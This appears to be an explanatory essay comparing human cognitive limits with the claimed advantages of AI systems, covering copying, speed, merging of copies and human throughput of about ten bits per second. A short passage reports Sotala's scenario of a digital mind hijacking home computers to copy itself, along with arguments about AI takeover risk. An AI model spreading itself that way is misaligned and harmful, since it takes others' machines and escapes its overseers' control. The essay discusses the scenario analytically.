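# Is human intelligence limited by biology in ways machines can avoid? Serial thought, slow communication and slow learning

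## The argument that machines can escape human limits

A trained AI model is a file that can be copied, and each copy has every skill the original had. Surgeons, by contrast, pass on their skills slowly, through talk, demonstration and correction. In the United States, training a new surgeon takes four years of medical school and at least five more of supervised practice. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the size of the largest current models in the terabytes, and a network link of ten gigabits per second carries one terabyte in about a quarter of an hour. Training the original model costs a great deal, and each copy needs costly chips to run on, but the training does not have to be repeated.

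Many writers on AI risk argue that software can avoid some biological limits on human intelligence. People attend to one demanding task at a time, pass on ideas through speech and writing, and each start learning from scratch with only one lifetime to learn in. These writers say software can run faster, exist in many copies, and directly pass on what it has learned. If they are right, machines could pull far ahead of people even if no single machine reasoned better than a clever person.

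The argument uses three technical terms. A *bit* is the information gained from the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely items takes three such questions, or three bits. *Throughput* is the number of bits per second that a person or system turns into distinguishable correct actions. Someone who presses the right key out of eight, twice a second and without mistakes, has a throughput of six bits per second. *Bandwidth* is the number of bits per second that a link between two minds or machines can carry. A video call may have a bandwidth of millions of bits per second while the viewer acts on very few of them.

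Steps in a task are *serial* if one must finish before the next can start, and *parallel* if they can run at the same time. If the fifth line of a proof depends on the fourth, those two steps are serial. Marking a hundred exam papers is parallel work, since a hundred markers could each take one.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A *copy* is one of several running instances of a model with identical weights. An *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to complete a task. Ten thousand agents running on the same set of weights are ten thousand copies, even if they do different jobs.

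### Human limits and the strengths that may come from them

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Tom Griffiths (2020) compared human intelligence with AI to ask what is distinctive about it. His answer starts from three limits. People have only one lifetime to learn in, and their computation is limited to what a single brain can do. Their communication is limited to speech, gesture and writing because nobody can move the contents of one brain into another.

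These limits "cascade", in Griffiths's word, so that each makes the others worse. A short life caps how much thinking a brain can do, and the brain cannot grow to compensate. The obvious way around both limits is to pool the experience and thinking of many people, but this is slow because people can communicate only a little information at a time.

Griffiths then derives human strengths from the same limits. A learner with little time must get a lot from a few examples, so it benefits from strong prior expectations about the world and from getting better at learning. A thinker with little computing power benefits from breaking large problems into subgoals and choosing carefully what to think about. Creatures that cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another need language and teaching, which let each generation build on the last.

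This argument about design shows that a mind under such limits would benefit from these traits. That makes it plausible that the limits produced them, but the argument does not trace how the traits arose in human history. It still complicates the case for machine advantage. If fast learning is a response to having little time, a machine with plenty of time is under no pressure to learn fast, so removing a limit may also remove a strength. Today's language models do learn from far more text than any person ever encounters.

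Machines can also face the three limits, and Griffiths discusses conditions under which they do. A robot that has to learn by handling real objects, for example, gains experience only as fast as those objects fall, roll and break. Adding more robots helps only if they can share what they learn.

### What software might do that brains cannot

Kaj Sotala made one of the first systematic lists of the advantages machines would have over humans in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). He was then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His "digital minds" include artificial general intelligence, which is software with abilities as broad as a person's, and "uploads", which are hypothetical human minds transferred into software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a very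 similar list two years later in his book *Superintelligence*, and the research group AI Impacts has reprinted that list as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| Kind of advantage | Sotala | Bostrom, via AI Impacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster thought | Greater serial speed | Faster components, faster internal signals |
| More thought at once | Greater parallel power, more memory | More components, more storage |
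| Numbers | Copyability | Duplicability |
| Shared purpose | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination |
| Shared knowledge | Better communication, transfer of skills | Memory sharing |
| Self-change | Better algorithms, new mental modules, adjustable motivation | Editability, new modules and algorithms |
| On one list only | Freedom from human biases | Reliability, lifespan, extra sensors |

Speed is the simplest of these. Sotala notes that a mind with twice the serial power of a human brain might live through two seconds for each of ours, and even a 10% edge would give it more than an extra month of thinking every year. Bostrom explains the physical basis for this advantage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. He infers from the slowness of neurons that anything the brain does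 in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, so it must do a great many things in parallel.

The ten-million figure compares components, and a single processor cycle accomplishes far less than a thought does. A large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce one word. The ratio shows that electronics could allow much faster thinking, but it can't be used to estimate how much faster any particular machine would think.

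Extra parallel power is worth less than it may sound, and Sotala gives the reason in the form of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it a little under ten times faster than one. No number of processors can make it ten times faster, because the serial tenth still takes as long as before. But more processors can handle a larger problem, or the same problem in finer detail. Sotala therefore expects parallel power to act more like a bigger working memory, which lets a mind weigh more considerations at once.

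The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise a related distinction from Bostrom's book. A "speed superintelligence" does what a person does, only faster. A "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller minds working together, and a "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The notes give the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. Copying a model gives a collective gain, but much talk of "millions of AI workers" wrongly treats it as a gain in speed.

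Copying is still the sharpest contrast with biology. A person takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child over 18 years. Copying a digital mind requires only access to hardware that can run it. Sotala estimated that a mind which hijacked home computers as successfully as the best malware writers could make 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that the mind needed ten trillion operations a second and that personal computers would become a hundred times more powerful. A model with terabytes of weights does not fit in the memory of an ordinary home computer, so for the largest current systems the number of copies depends on access to data centres.

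The benefits of having many copies also depend on how well they work together. Human groups achieve much less than they could because some members pursue their own interests or leave the effort to others. Bostrom imagines a "copy clan" of near-identical programs that would avoid this problem by sharing one goal. Sotala is more cautious about uploads, which might cooperate no better than people do now. A large population of them could then even be a disadvantage.

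The last group of advantages concerns Griffiths's third limit. Sotala traces misunderstanding to people attaching different concepts to the same word. Copies of one mind would share their concepts, so they should misunderstand each other less. Digital minds might also communicate through channels with much higher bandwidth than speech, and one that had mastered a skill might pass it to the others as a self-contained module. Bostrom pictures a billion copies that synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned in the previous hour. He adds that direct transfer needs a standard format for what the minds know, a restriction that later retellings tend to omit. Two arbitrary machine minds would not share such a format, and neither would the first generation of uploads.

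### Why the advantages matter for risk

Sotala connects the list to catastrophe through "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. This includes intelligence, but also allies, resources and the ability to get more of both. A large, well-coordinated population of only moderately clever minds could therefore have a lot of it. He sees a danger if digital minds as a group have more optimization power than humanity and very different goals. People's preferences are complicated, and he thinks it quite possible that only a narrow range of goals, if achieved, would lead to results most people could accept.

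*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the case more boldly. It holds that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves and trade experiences. It claims that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, because human groups have often turned small leads in science or strategy into large ones. If so, the risk argument needs at least one of the advantages on Sotala's list to be large and to turn into actual ability. Whether any of them will is an empirical question that the laws of physics don't settle.

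Sotala qualifies his argument. The hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, and copying depends on having enough hardware. He writes that nearly every other advantage on his list depends on minds being easy to modify. Better communication, transfer of skills, perfect co-operation and new mental modules are all weaker advantages if nobody, including the machine, understands the machine well enough to change it sensibly. He also reports the reply that human organisations already extend individual ability in much the same way.

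Sotala wrote of minds that are "easy to understand and modify", as if the two went together, but in neural networks they have turned out to be separate. Engineers can change a network's weights by training it further, but they only partly understand what any given weight does. They can still copy a network, since copying takes no understanding. Moving a single skill from one mind to another as a self-contained module looks harder, because a network has no labelled compartment that contains the skill.

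### Firms made of copies

Patel gives a vivid recent version of the argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He supposes that AI can already do nearly anything a person can, and asks what a company staffed entirely by such systems would be like. Patel thinks most people focus on how intelligent each system will be and overlook what the systems could do together because they are digital.

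Patel's running example is Google. The company cannot hire a million engineers as good as its best ones, but it could run a million copies of an AI that good, each with the original's judgement and unwritten know-how. It could also copy entire successful teams. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but Patel imagines copies of an "AI Sundar" replacing all 30,000 middle managers, reviewing code and answering customers according to a single plan.

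A central model would then absorb what each copy had learned, using written summaries, direct edits to its weights, or shared internal states (the numbers a model computes before it produces any words). Patel calls this merging, though machine-learning researchers usually use that word more narrowly, for combining the weights of separately trained models. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made a related argument about copies that share weights.

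Patel's argument depends mostly on merging. He takes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich the idea that societies innovate faster when they have more people and when ideas flow more freely between them. A firm of AIs could have a far larger population than any human company and, if merging works, would lose almost nothing when sharing ideas. Because it is made of software, the whole firm could also be copied. Patel cites the essayist Gwern Branwen's observation that successful human companies do not take over the world by cloning themselves, because people cannot be cloned along with their habits and working relationships.

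Patel labels all this loose speculation and says he is "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms would work. His prose sounds more confident than that, and the estimate already assumes human-level AI. He also acknowledges that a firm that plans everything internally still needs an outside test of whether its plans are good, which profit and loss now provide. In a footnote, he allows that the AIs might do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, since a narrow channel forces the sender to compress experience into something worth passing on. That is close to Griffiths's point about language, and it is in tension with the main text, which treats the near-perfect transfer of everything as the great advantage.

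In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected AIs that "copy and merge all their learnings" to arrive within a decade or two. He credited the researcher Beren Millidge with the suggestion that agents might go out to work and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind". He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing that the others had missed.

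Machines still lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience after training has ended. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel describes it as a future development. Today's agents mostly leave written notes for the next session, which he compares to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, each reading the previous student's notes and then trying to play. However many notes there were, the last student would not play well on the first attempt. Patel also concedes that combining many separately updated sets of weights into one model may be harder than updating a single set, and says only that "in due time that too will be solved".

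Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that it is a serious obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said there is some evidence that it is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither view settles whether the lessons of a million copies could be combined, the step Patel's firm needs most.

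### Four questions for each limit

The argument combines claims about several human limits and several ways machines might avoid them, and some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Copying a file is routine, for example, while a billion minds that synchronise every hour remain a thought experiment. Four questions help in assessing each case separately.

1. How large is the limit? Speech is slow compared with a network cable, but that costs people little unless they have much more to pass on than speech can carry.
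2. Is its cause biological, or one that any thinker would face? The firing rate of neurons is a fact about biology. The serial part of a job holds up a data centre as surely as it holds up a person.
3. Has anyone shown machines escaping it? An argument that software could in principle do something is weaker evidence than a working system, and a system that manages it under narrow conditions may not manage it under others.
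4. How much ability does the escape add? If a model cannot solve a problem, a thousand copies of it may simply fail a thousand times. They may also try a thousand different approaches, one of which works, provided that something can recognise the right answer when it turns up.

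## How fast people think and act: the estimate of ten bits per second

A skilled typist copying a manuscript turns about ten bits of information into correct keystrokes every second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that people do not greatly exceed this rate at any other task, including solving puzzles, memorising cards and playing video games.

According to The New York Times (2024), Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to give an introductory class some basic numbers about the brain and found that nobody had established how fast people think and act. He and Zheng, a graduate student in his laboratory, gathered timed performances from psychology experiments, memory contests and e-sports and converted each into bits per second, without running new experiments. *Neuron* published their review in its 2025 volume.

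### Counting the bits in behaviour

Suppose an observer tries to guess what a person will do in the next second. The harder the guess, the more information the observer gains from seeing what happens. Information theory measures this uncertainty as entropy:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action *a*, and the sum runs over all possible actions.

The result depends on how finely the observer divides up behaviour. Holding a key down for 91 milliseconds is physically different from holding it for 92, and counting such differences would inflate the total without limit. Zheng and Meister therefore measure people only on tasks with a clear standard of success. If the task is to copy a text, hitting a different key is a different action and hitting the same key harder is not. They also subtract the part of behaviour that is noise:

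I = H(A) − H(A|C)

*C* is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows that context. An observer who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke of a perfect typist, so this term is zero and all of H(A) counts.

An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, the sum is:

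2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The estimate counts each character as one bit because English is highly predictable. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit that a reader could not have guessed. If each character were instead picked at random from the 26 letters and a space, it would carry nearly five bits, and the typist's rate would be close to 50 bits per second. Typists depend on the predictability of English, and they type much more slowly when the characters are random.

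Perhaps a typist's fingers hold her back. Competitive blindfolded solving of the Rubik's cube offers a check, because it separates taking in information from acting on it. The competitor studies a scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 on inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵ (the preprint misprints the exponent as 16, but its figure of 65 bits is right). The rate during inspection was therefore:

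65 bits / 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

Cherry took in information from the cube at about the same rate as a typist produces it, though he hardly had to move. Blindfolded solvers also tend to spend about as much time looking at the cube as turning it, which suggests that slow hands are not the main obstacle.

Inspection still involves memorising as well as seeing, so memory could be the slow part. Zheng and Meister respond with a contest in which people memorise a shuffled deck and reproduce it five minutes later. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder learned one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. Holding the information for minutes instead of seconds did not lower the rate, which rules out one kind of memory limit. But the contest doesn't measure how fast people could see the cards if they did not have to remember them.

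### How exact is "ten"?

The figures that Zheng and Meister collected run from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

| Task | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
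| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |

Some of these entries are less reliable than others. The table lists 7 bits per second for Tetris, but the assumptions behind that figure, up to 36 possible placements for a piece and three to four pieces a second, give 16 to 21. For StarCraft, a strategy game in which the fastest players make 1,000 actions a minute, the table lists 10 bits per second, but the calculation in the appendix gives 16.7. The object-recognition figure comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw sixteen drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each name is a choice among a thousand common nouns, it carries ten bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But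 that half second doesn't include the time people took to answer after the drawings disappeared.

The figure of ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The authors expect some of their numbers to be off by a factor of two in either direction.

Other laboratories have found similar rates. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with an ordinary computer mouse averaged between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) had eleven people follow a moving target with a joystick, and separated the movements people could plan by predicting the target from the corrections they made as they tracked it. The corrections carried about 1 bit per second when the target was easy to predict and up to 12 when it was hard. People seem to work only as fast as a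 task rewards, so ten bits per second looks more like a ceiling on demanding tasks than a constant rate.

Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a lower figure of 3 to 4 bits per second in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. Cognitive control means selecting and prioritising information, especially when some of it conflicts. Thirty people saw one, three or five arrows around a central cross for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, before diamond shapes covered the arrows. They then pressed a button to show which way most of the arrows had pointed. People were almost always right when all the arrows agreed. They made more mistakes when the arrows were more evenly split and when they had less time to look.

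To turn accuracy into a rate, Wu and colleagues assumed that people check small groups of arrows at random until they find a group that all point the same way. If five arrows are split three to two, only one in ten groups of three contains only matching arrows, so a viewer must scan about 30 arrows on average. The researchers treated the base-2 logarithm of 30, which is 4.9, as the difficulty of the display in bits. The capacity that best fitted people's accuracy was 3 to 4 bits per second, which corresponds to scanning 8 to 16 arrows a second.

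This number is not comparable with the typist's ten bits per second. Wu and colleagues took the logarithm of a scanning speed, so doubling the speed adds one bit to the score instead of doubling it. By the typist's method, a choice between left and right gives at most one bit per trial, however many arrows the viewer had to scan.

### A billion bits in, ten bits out

The senses collect information far faster than people act on it. A single cone, the type of light-sensitive cell used in daytime vision, can signal about a hundred distinguishable levels of light and change about twenty times a second. Zheng and Meister calculate that a cone can carry about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye can together carry about 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounding this input to 10⁹ bits per second and dividing it by the 10 bits per second at which people act gives a ratio of 10⁸, or a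 hundred million. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister calls this ratio the largest unexplained number in brain science (*Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*).

The two numbers in this ratio measure different things. The billion is a capacity, the most bits per second that the cones could carry if each one received its own rapidly changing light. Real scenes contain much less information because many neighbouring points look alike. The ten is what remains of the typist's output after everything predictable is removed. The eye also compresses the signal. The paper estimates that the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, which reduces the ratio to ten million. Even if the original ratio of 100 million were a thousand times too large, a factor of 100,000 would remain.

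Any system that makes decisions, whether a brain or a machine, has to reduce a lot of data to a little. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It takes in an image of 1.2 million bits and produces a ten-bit label. It is stranger that people seem to make only one such reduction at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between input and output would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at ten bits per second.

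### Are slow neurons to blame?

Slow neurons are one possible reason people think and act at only an estimated ten bits per second. Neurons fire far less often than a processor cycles, as Bostrom noted, and they are also slow to pass signals on. Textbooks put the delay at a typical synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to the next, at around a millisecond, enough time for about two million processor cycles. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) puts the speed of signals in electronic devices at around 10⁸ metres a second, which is a million times faster.

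Together, these delays are long enough for people to notice. *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain* says that a signal from the retina takes about 60 milliseconds or more to excite the visual cortex, and that an adult takes about a fifth of a second to react to something seen. In the joystick task, ten of the eleven people took 230 to 270 milliseconds to turn what they saw into movement. *Evolution of the human brain* makes the general case for the hardware explanation, arguing that a neural structure is limited by its wiring and the time it needs to process signals.

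But a system can have both long delays and high throughput. Cones are slow, yet the retina carries over a billion bits per second because millions of cones work in parallel.

Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information a single neuron transmits. Experiments on many species suggest that each spike, the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal, conveys about two bits. A typical neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second, so it transmits about ten bits per second, the same as their estimate for a whole person. They also reject the idea that the brain needs vast numbers of neurons to average out noise. A single fibre of the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and in some experiments the responses of one cortical neuron distinguished two images as precisely as the monkey did.

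The brain appears to have enough neurons for making decisions. Zheng and Meister cite a simulation that reproduced many findings about simple decisions in monkeys with only 2,000 model neurons. Fruit flies can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion, and Meister told The Transmitter that there is no useful theory of why it needs so many.

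Slow neurons alone don't explain slow behaviour, but they may be part of the explanation. If the brain makes decisions one after another, each taking a fifth of a second and choosing among four equally likely options, it makes five two-bit decisions a second, or ten bits per second. By Bostrom's estimate of a hundred sequential steps per second, each decision could involve about twenty steps. A chip would finish the same twenty steps far sooner, even if it also made its decisions one at a time. Nobody has shown that the ten bits arise in this way, but the calculation illustrates how slow components could matter a great deal in a brain that makes one decision at a time and hardly at all in one that could make thousands at once.

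People may also be slow because they never needed to be faster. Zheng and Meister suggest that our ancestors settled into a way of life in which the world changed slowly enough for ten bits per second to be sufficient, and that even this rate is needed only in emergencies. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a related idea from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. Mammals' brains vary in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their rhythms have similar frequencies. Buzsáki suggests that the speed of muscles determines these frequencies, since the proteins that drive muscles differ little between mammals and a brain gains nothing by sending commands faster than its muscles can follow. Both ideas are speculative. If either is right, the limit is biological and a result of our evolutionary history, and a machine without muscles or such ancestors need not share it.

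Insects may show the same pattern. Zheng and Meister reanalysed an experiment on tethered flies that steered in response to a rotating scene and calculated an output of 0.62 bits per second. One neuron in a fly's visual system carries information about that kind of scene at about a hundred times that rate. The comparison covers only one dimension of flight, and a fly in free flight may well have a higher output.

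### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate ignores most of what the brain does to move the body. The university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. He and J. A. Pruszynski have since published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Cook's *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) cites the reply as an example of resistance to the estimate.

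Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has an interest in the matter, illustrates how large the missing part might be. Its calculation allows each of 14 groups of joints ten positions and records them ten times a second, so describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This assumes that every joint moves independently and that all positions are equally likely at every moment. Neither is true of a real body, because the knee's position is a good guide to the ankle's, and a leg's position a tenth of a second ago is a good guide to its position now. Without the correction for predictability, the typist's figure would also be nearly five times higher. Nobody has made the same correction for a person walking over rough ground, so the true number is unknown.

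Zheng and Meister's answer is that they count only the differences that matter to the task. They treat the fast, complex control of muscles as the work of an "outer brain" that serves a slow "inner" one. Jiang defends this distinction with the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The solver makes a single choice, and trained movements, reflexes, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. On this view, ten bits per second describes how fast people choose what to do. Zheng and Meister sometimes make the broader claim that all human behaviour, including motor function, runs at this speed. Sauerbrei's objection is a good argument against that broader claim, but by his own account it does not refute the narrower one.

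Zheng and Meister argue that many people's sense of taking in much more than they can report is an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, but a whole street seems sharp because people can look at any part of it whenever they like. Photographic memory is not a convincing exception. A 1970 report described one person who could mentally combine two patterns of 10,000 dots that she had seen on different days, which implies a rate of about 100 bits per second, but no supporting reports have followed. An artist known for drawing whole cities after a helicopter ride would have absorbed only about four bits per second if he correctly recalled 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after a 45-minute flight.

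Learning without awareness is a stronger objection to the estimate, because the eyes might feed the brain a great deal of information that people never notice but that still shapes them. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" considers experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Lines in the natural world run in all directions across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Learning this fact perfectly means gaining log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information. The paper argues that other statistics of natural scenes take just as little information to learn, because they are much the same in every part of the visual field.

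That is a good argument about the statistics of scenes, but people also learn accents, faces and how to ride a bicycle without being able to say what they learned, and the kittens provide little evidence about that kind of learning. Zheng and Meister accept that information could conceivably enter the brain this way, but say nobody has made a convincing proposal for it. The dispute also affects their estimate of how much a person can learn in a lifetime, which they base on the rate of ten bits per second.

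Finally, bits do not measure how good a thought is. A chess player choosing among about 30 legal moves makes a choice worth roughly five bits. If she thinks for five minutes before moving, her rate is less than 0.02 bits per second, far lower than that of a beginner who moves instantly. Jiang points out that a short sentence can also convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's language and history, because a few words call up what the listener already knows. The authors say that information theory is only one way to describe human experience, not a "magic bullet".

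Every rate in Zheng and Meister's table comes from behaviour that somebody could observe and score, so the table doesn't measure silent thought. The chess player's five minutes of thinking may have contained many more than five bits of intermediate decisions. Zheng and Meister maintain that thought runs no faster than action, and point out that even grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether people have a much faster inner stream of plans and meanings.

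### The same sum for a language model

The typist's formula also works for a machine that writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of words and average about four characters in English. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. This is an assumed round number, and actual speeds depend on the model and the hardware it runs on. Its output is then:

100 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 400 bits/s

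That is 40 times the typist's rate. The result is proportional to the assumed speed, so 50 tokens a second would give 200 bits per second. At 400 characters a second, the model would write about nine to fourteen times faster than a person reads, so a person checking every word could not keep up with even one copy.

A fortyfold advantage is large, but it is tiny compared with the ten-million-fold speed gap between processors and neurons. It is so much smaller because each token takes many operations and the model has to finish one token before starting the next.

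The comparison measures only speed. A typist's keystrokes count because they match a manuscript, and 400 bits per second would be a fair measure of throughput for a model that copied a text without mistakes. But when a model writes an essay, there is no manuscript to match, and the formula gives a sound proof the same score as fluent nonsense of the same length. Models can also resemble the chess player. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a yes/no question takes 20 seconds to deliver one bit, or 0.05 bits per second, and a person who already knew the answer would be faster.

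The value of the extra speed therefore depends on the task. It is worth a lot in StarCraft, where Zheng and Meister note that tournaments admit software players only if they are slowed to a rate of action that humans can sustain. They also predict that machines will excel at every task people now perform because computing power keeps doubling, but this does not follow from their measurements. Speed helps a player who can already pick good moves, and bits per second do not measure that ability.

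## Why people do one demanding task at a time

Most people can talk while they walk, but very few can do mental arithmetic while following an argument. This is odd, because the brain does much else in parallel. The primary visual cortex contains about 10,000 modules that work simultaneously, each analysing a small patch of the scene. Hearing also begins in parallel, with separate channels for different pitches, yet a guest at a noisy party follows only one conversation. Zheng and Meister point out that the brain picks out one speaker before it divides the sound into words, even though following many conversations would be more useful than following one.

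If people could think along many lines at once, their throughput might be far above the estimated ten bits per second. Software does not have to share the limit of one line of thought at a time if that limit is a quirk of animal brains, but it may well share it if the cause is how networks learn.

### Two signals, two responses

Psychologists measure the limit with tasks much simpler than conversation. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it was high or low. A moment later a letter appears on a screen, and the person presses the matching key. The experimenter varies the gap between the two signals. When the gap is long, people respond to the letter as fast as if it had appeared alone. When it is short, they respond to the tone at roughly normal speed but more slowly to the letter.

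Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, after the brief pause in which a neuron that has just fired cannot fire again. It occurs even when people hear one signal and see the other, and when they respond to one by speaking and to the other with a hand. So the two tasks must be competing for something between the senses and the muscles.

Harold Pashler's 1994 review *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* made the best-known case for a *central bottleneck*, a stage of thought that handles only one decision at a time. The model divides each task into perception, decision and movement. Perception and movement in one task can overlap with any stage of the other, but the second decision cannot begin until the first has finished.

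Suppose perception takes 100 milliseconds, decision 150 and movement 100, so either task alone takes 350. The table shows the timing of the second task, in milliseconds from the first signal.

| Event | Signals 50 ms apart | Signals 300 ms apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second signal appears | 50 | 300 |
| Perception of it ends | 150 | 400 |
| First decision ends | 250 | 250 |
| Second decision starts | 250 | 400 |
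| Second decision ends | 400 | 550 |
| Second response | 500 | 650 |
| Time from second signal to response | 450 | 350 |

The second task waits 100 milliseconds for the first decision to finish when the gap is shorter, but it doesn't wait when the gap is longer, because the first decision is over before the second task reaches the bottleneck. For any gap *g* of up to 150 milliseconds, the second response takes 350 + (150 − *g*) milliseconds, so shortening the gap by a millisecond adds a millisecond to the response time.

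Less obviously, the model also predicts that dimming the letter should slow the response less when the signals are close together. Suppose dimming increases the time needed to perceive the letter from 100 milliseconds to 150. The response should slow by the full 50 milliseconds when the signals are 300 milliseconds apart, but not at all when they are 50 apart, because perception then ends 200 milliseconds after the first signal and the bottleneck is busy until 250. But a harder decision about the letter should slow the response at either gap. Pashler reviewed experiments that broadly showed this pattern. It is better evidence for the model than the delay itself, since many theories could explain a delay.

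A harder choice in the first task should also delay the second task for longer. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) cites Hick's law, which holds that the time needed to choose grows in proportion to the information in the choice. At the 5 bits per second measured in the lamp-and-key experiments, doubling the number of equally likely lamps adds one bit, or about 200 milliseconds. If all of that time falls in the decision stage, doubling the options in the first task could delay the second response by up to a further 200 milliseconds, even though the second task is the same.

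### What practice changes

Zheng and Meister describe central processing as apparently "strictly serial". Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported evidence against so strict a limit in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001). In one task, people pressed a key to show where a mark had appeared. In the other, they said a number to identify the pitch of a tone. The mark and tone could come at the same time, and people were told to treat both tasks as equally important. After a few sessions of practice, at least some people did the two tasks together almost as fast as they did each one alone.

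David Meyer and David Kieras had already proposed a theory in 1997 that could accommodate such a result. They argued that the mind can make several decisions at once, and that people queue tasks as a strategy. Experimenters usually encourage this by telling people to answer the first signal first. Someone who worked on both tasks at once would sometimes answer in the wrong order, so a careful person delays the second task. Schumacher and colleagues likewise found that how much the tasks interfered depended on the priorities people were given and on how cautious they chose to be.

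The theory's prediction depends on the stage at which people hold back the second task. In the example with a 50-millisecond gap, a person who could make both decisions at once would finish the second 300 milliseconds after the first signal. If she then waited until her first response, at 350 milliseconds, before starting to move, her second response would come 400 milliseconds after its own signal. If she instead delayed the second decision until the first was over, the response would come 450 milliseconds after its signal, exactly as in the bottleneck model. Because the theory allows the delay at different stages, it can fit many results, but it is also hard to refute with response times alone.

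Defenders of the bottleneck can explain the effect of practice too. Suppose practice shortens each decision to 50 milliseconds, and it takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the mark and 150 to perceive the tone. If both signals arrive together, the decision about the mark ends at 150 milliseconds, just as the decision about the tone starts. Neither task waits, although the person still makes only one decision at a time. Perfect time-sharing therefore rules out a bottleneck only if the two decisions must have overlapped.

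The evidence suggests that people strongly tend to handle new or demanding tasks one at a time. It doesn't establish that the brain has a single channel whose capacity training can't increase. A good explanation should account for why tasks interfere with each other at first and why practice reduces that interference.

### A brain built to steer one body

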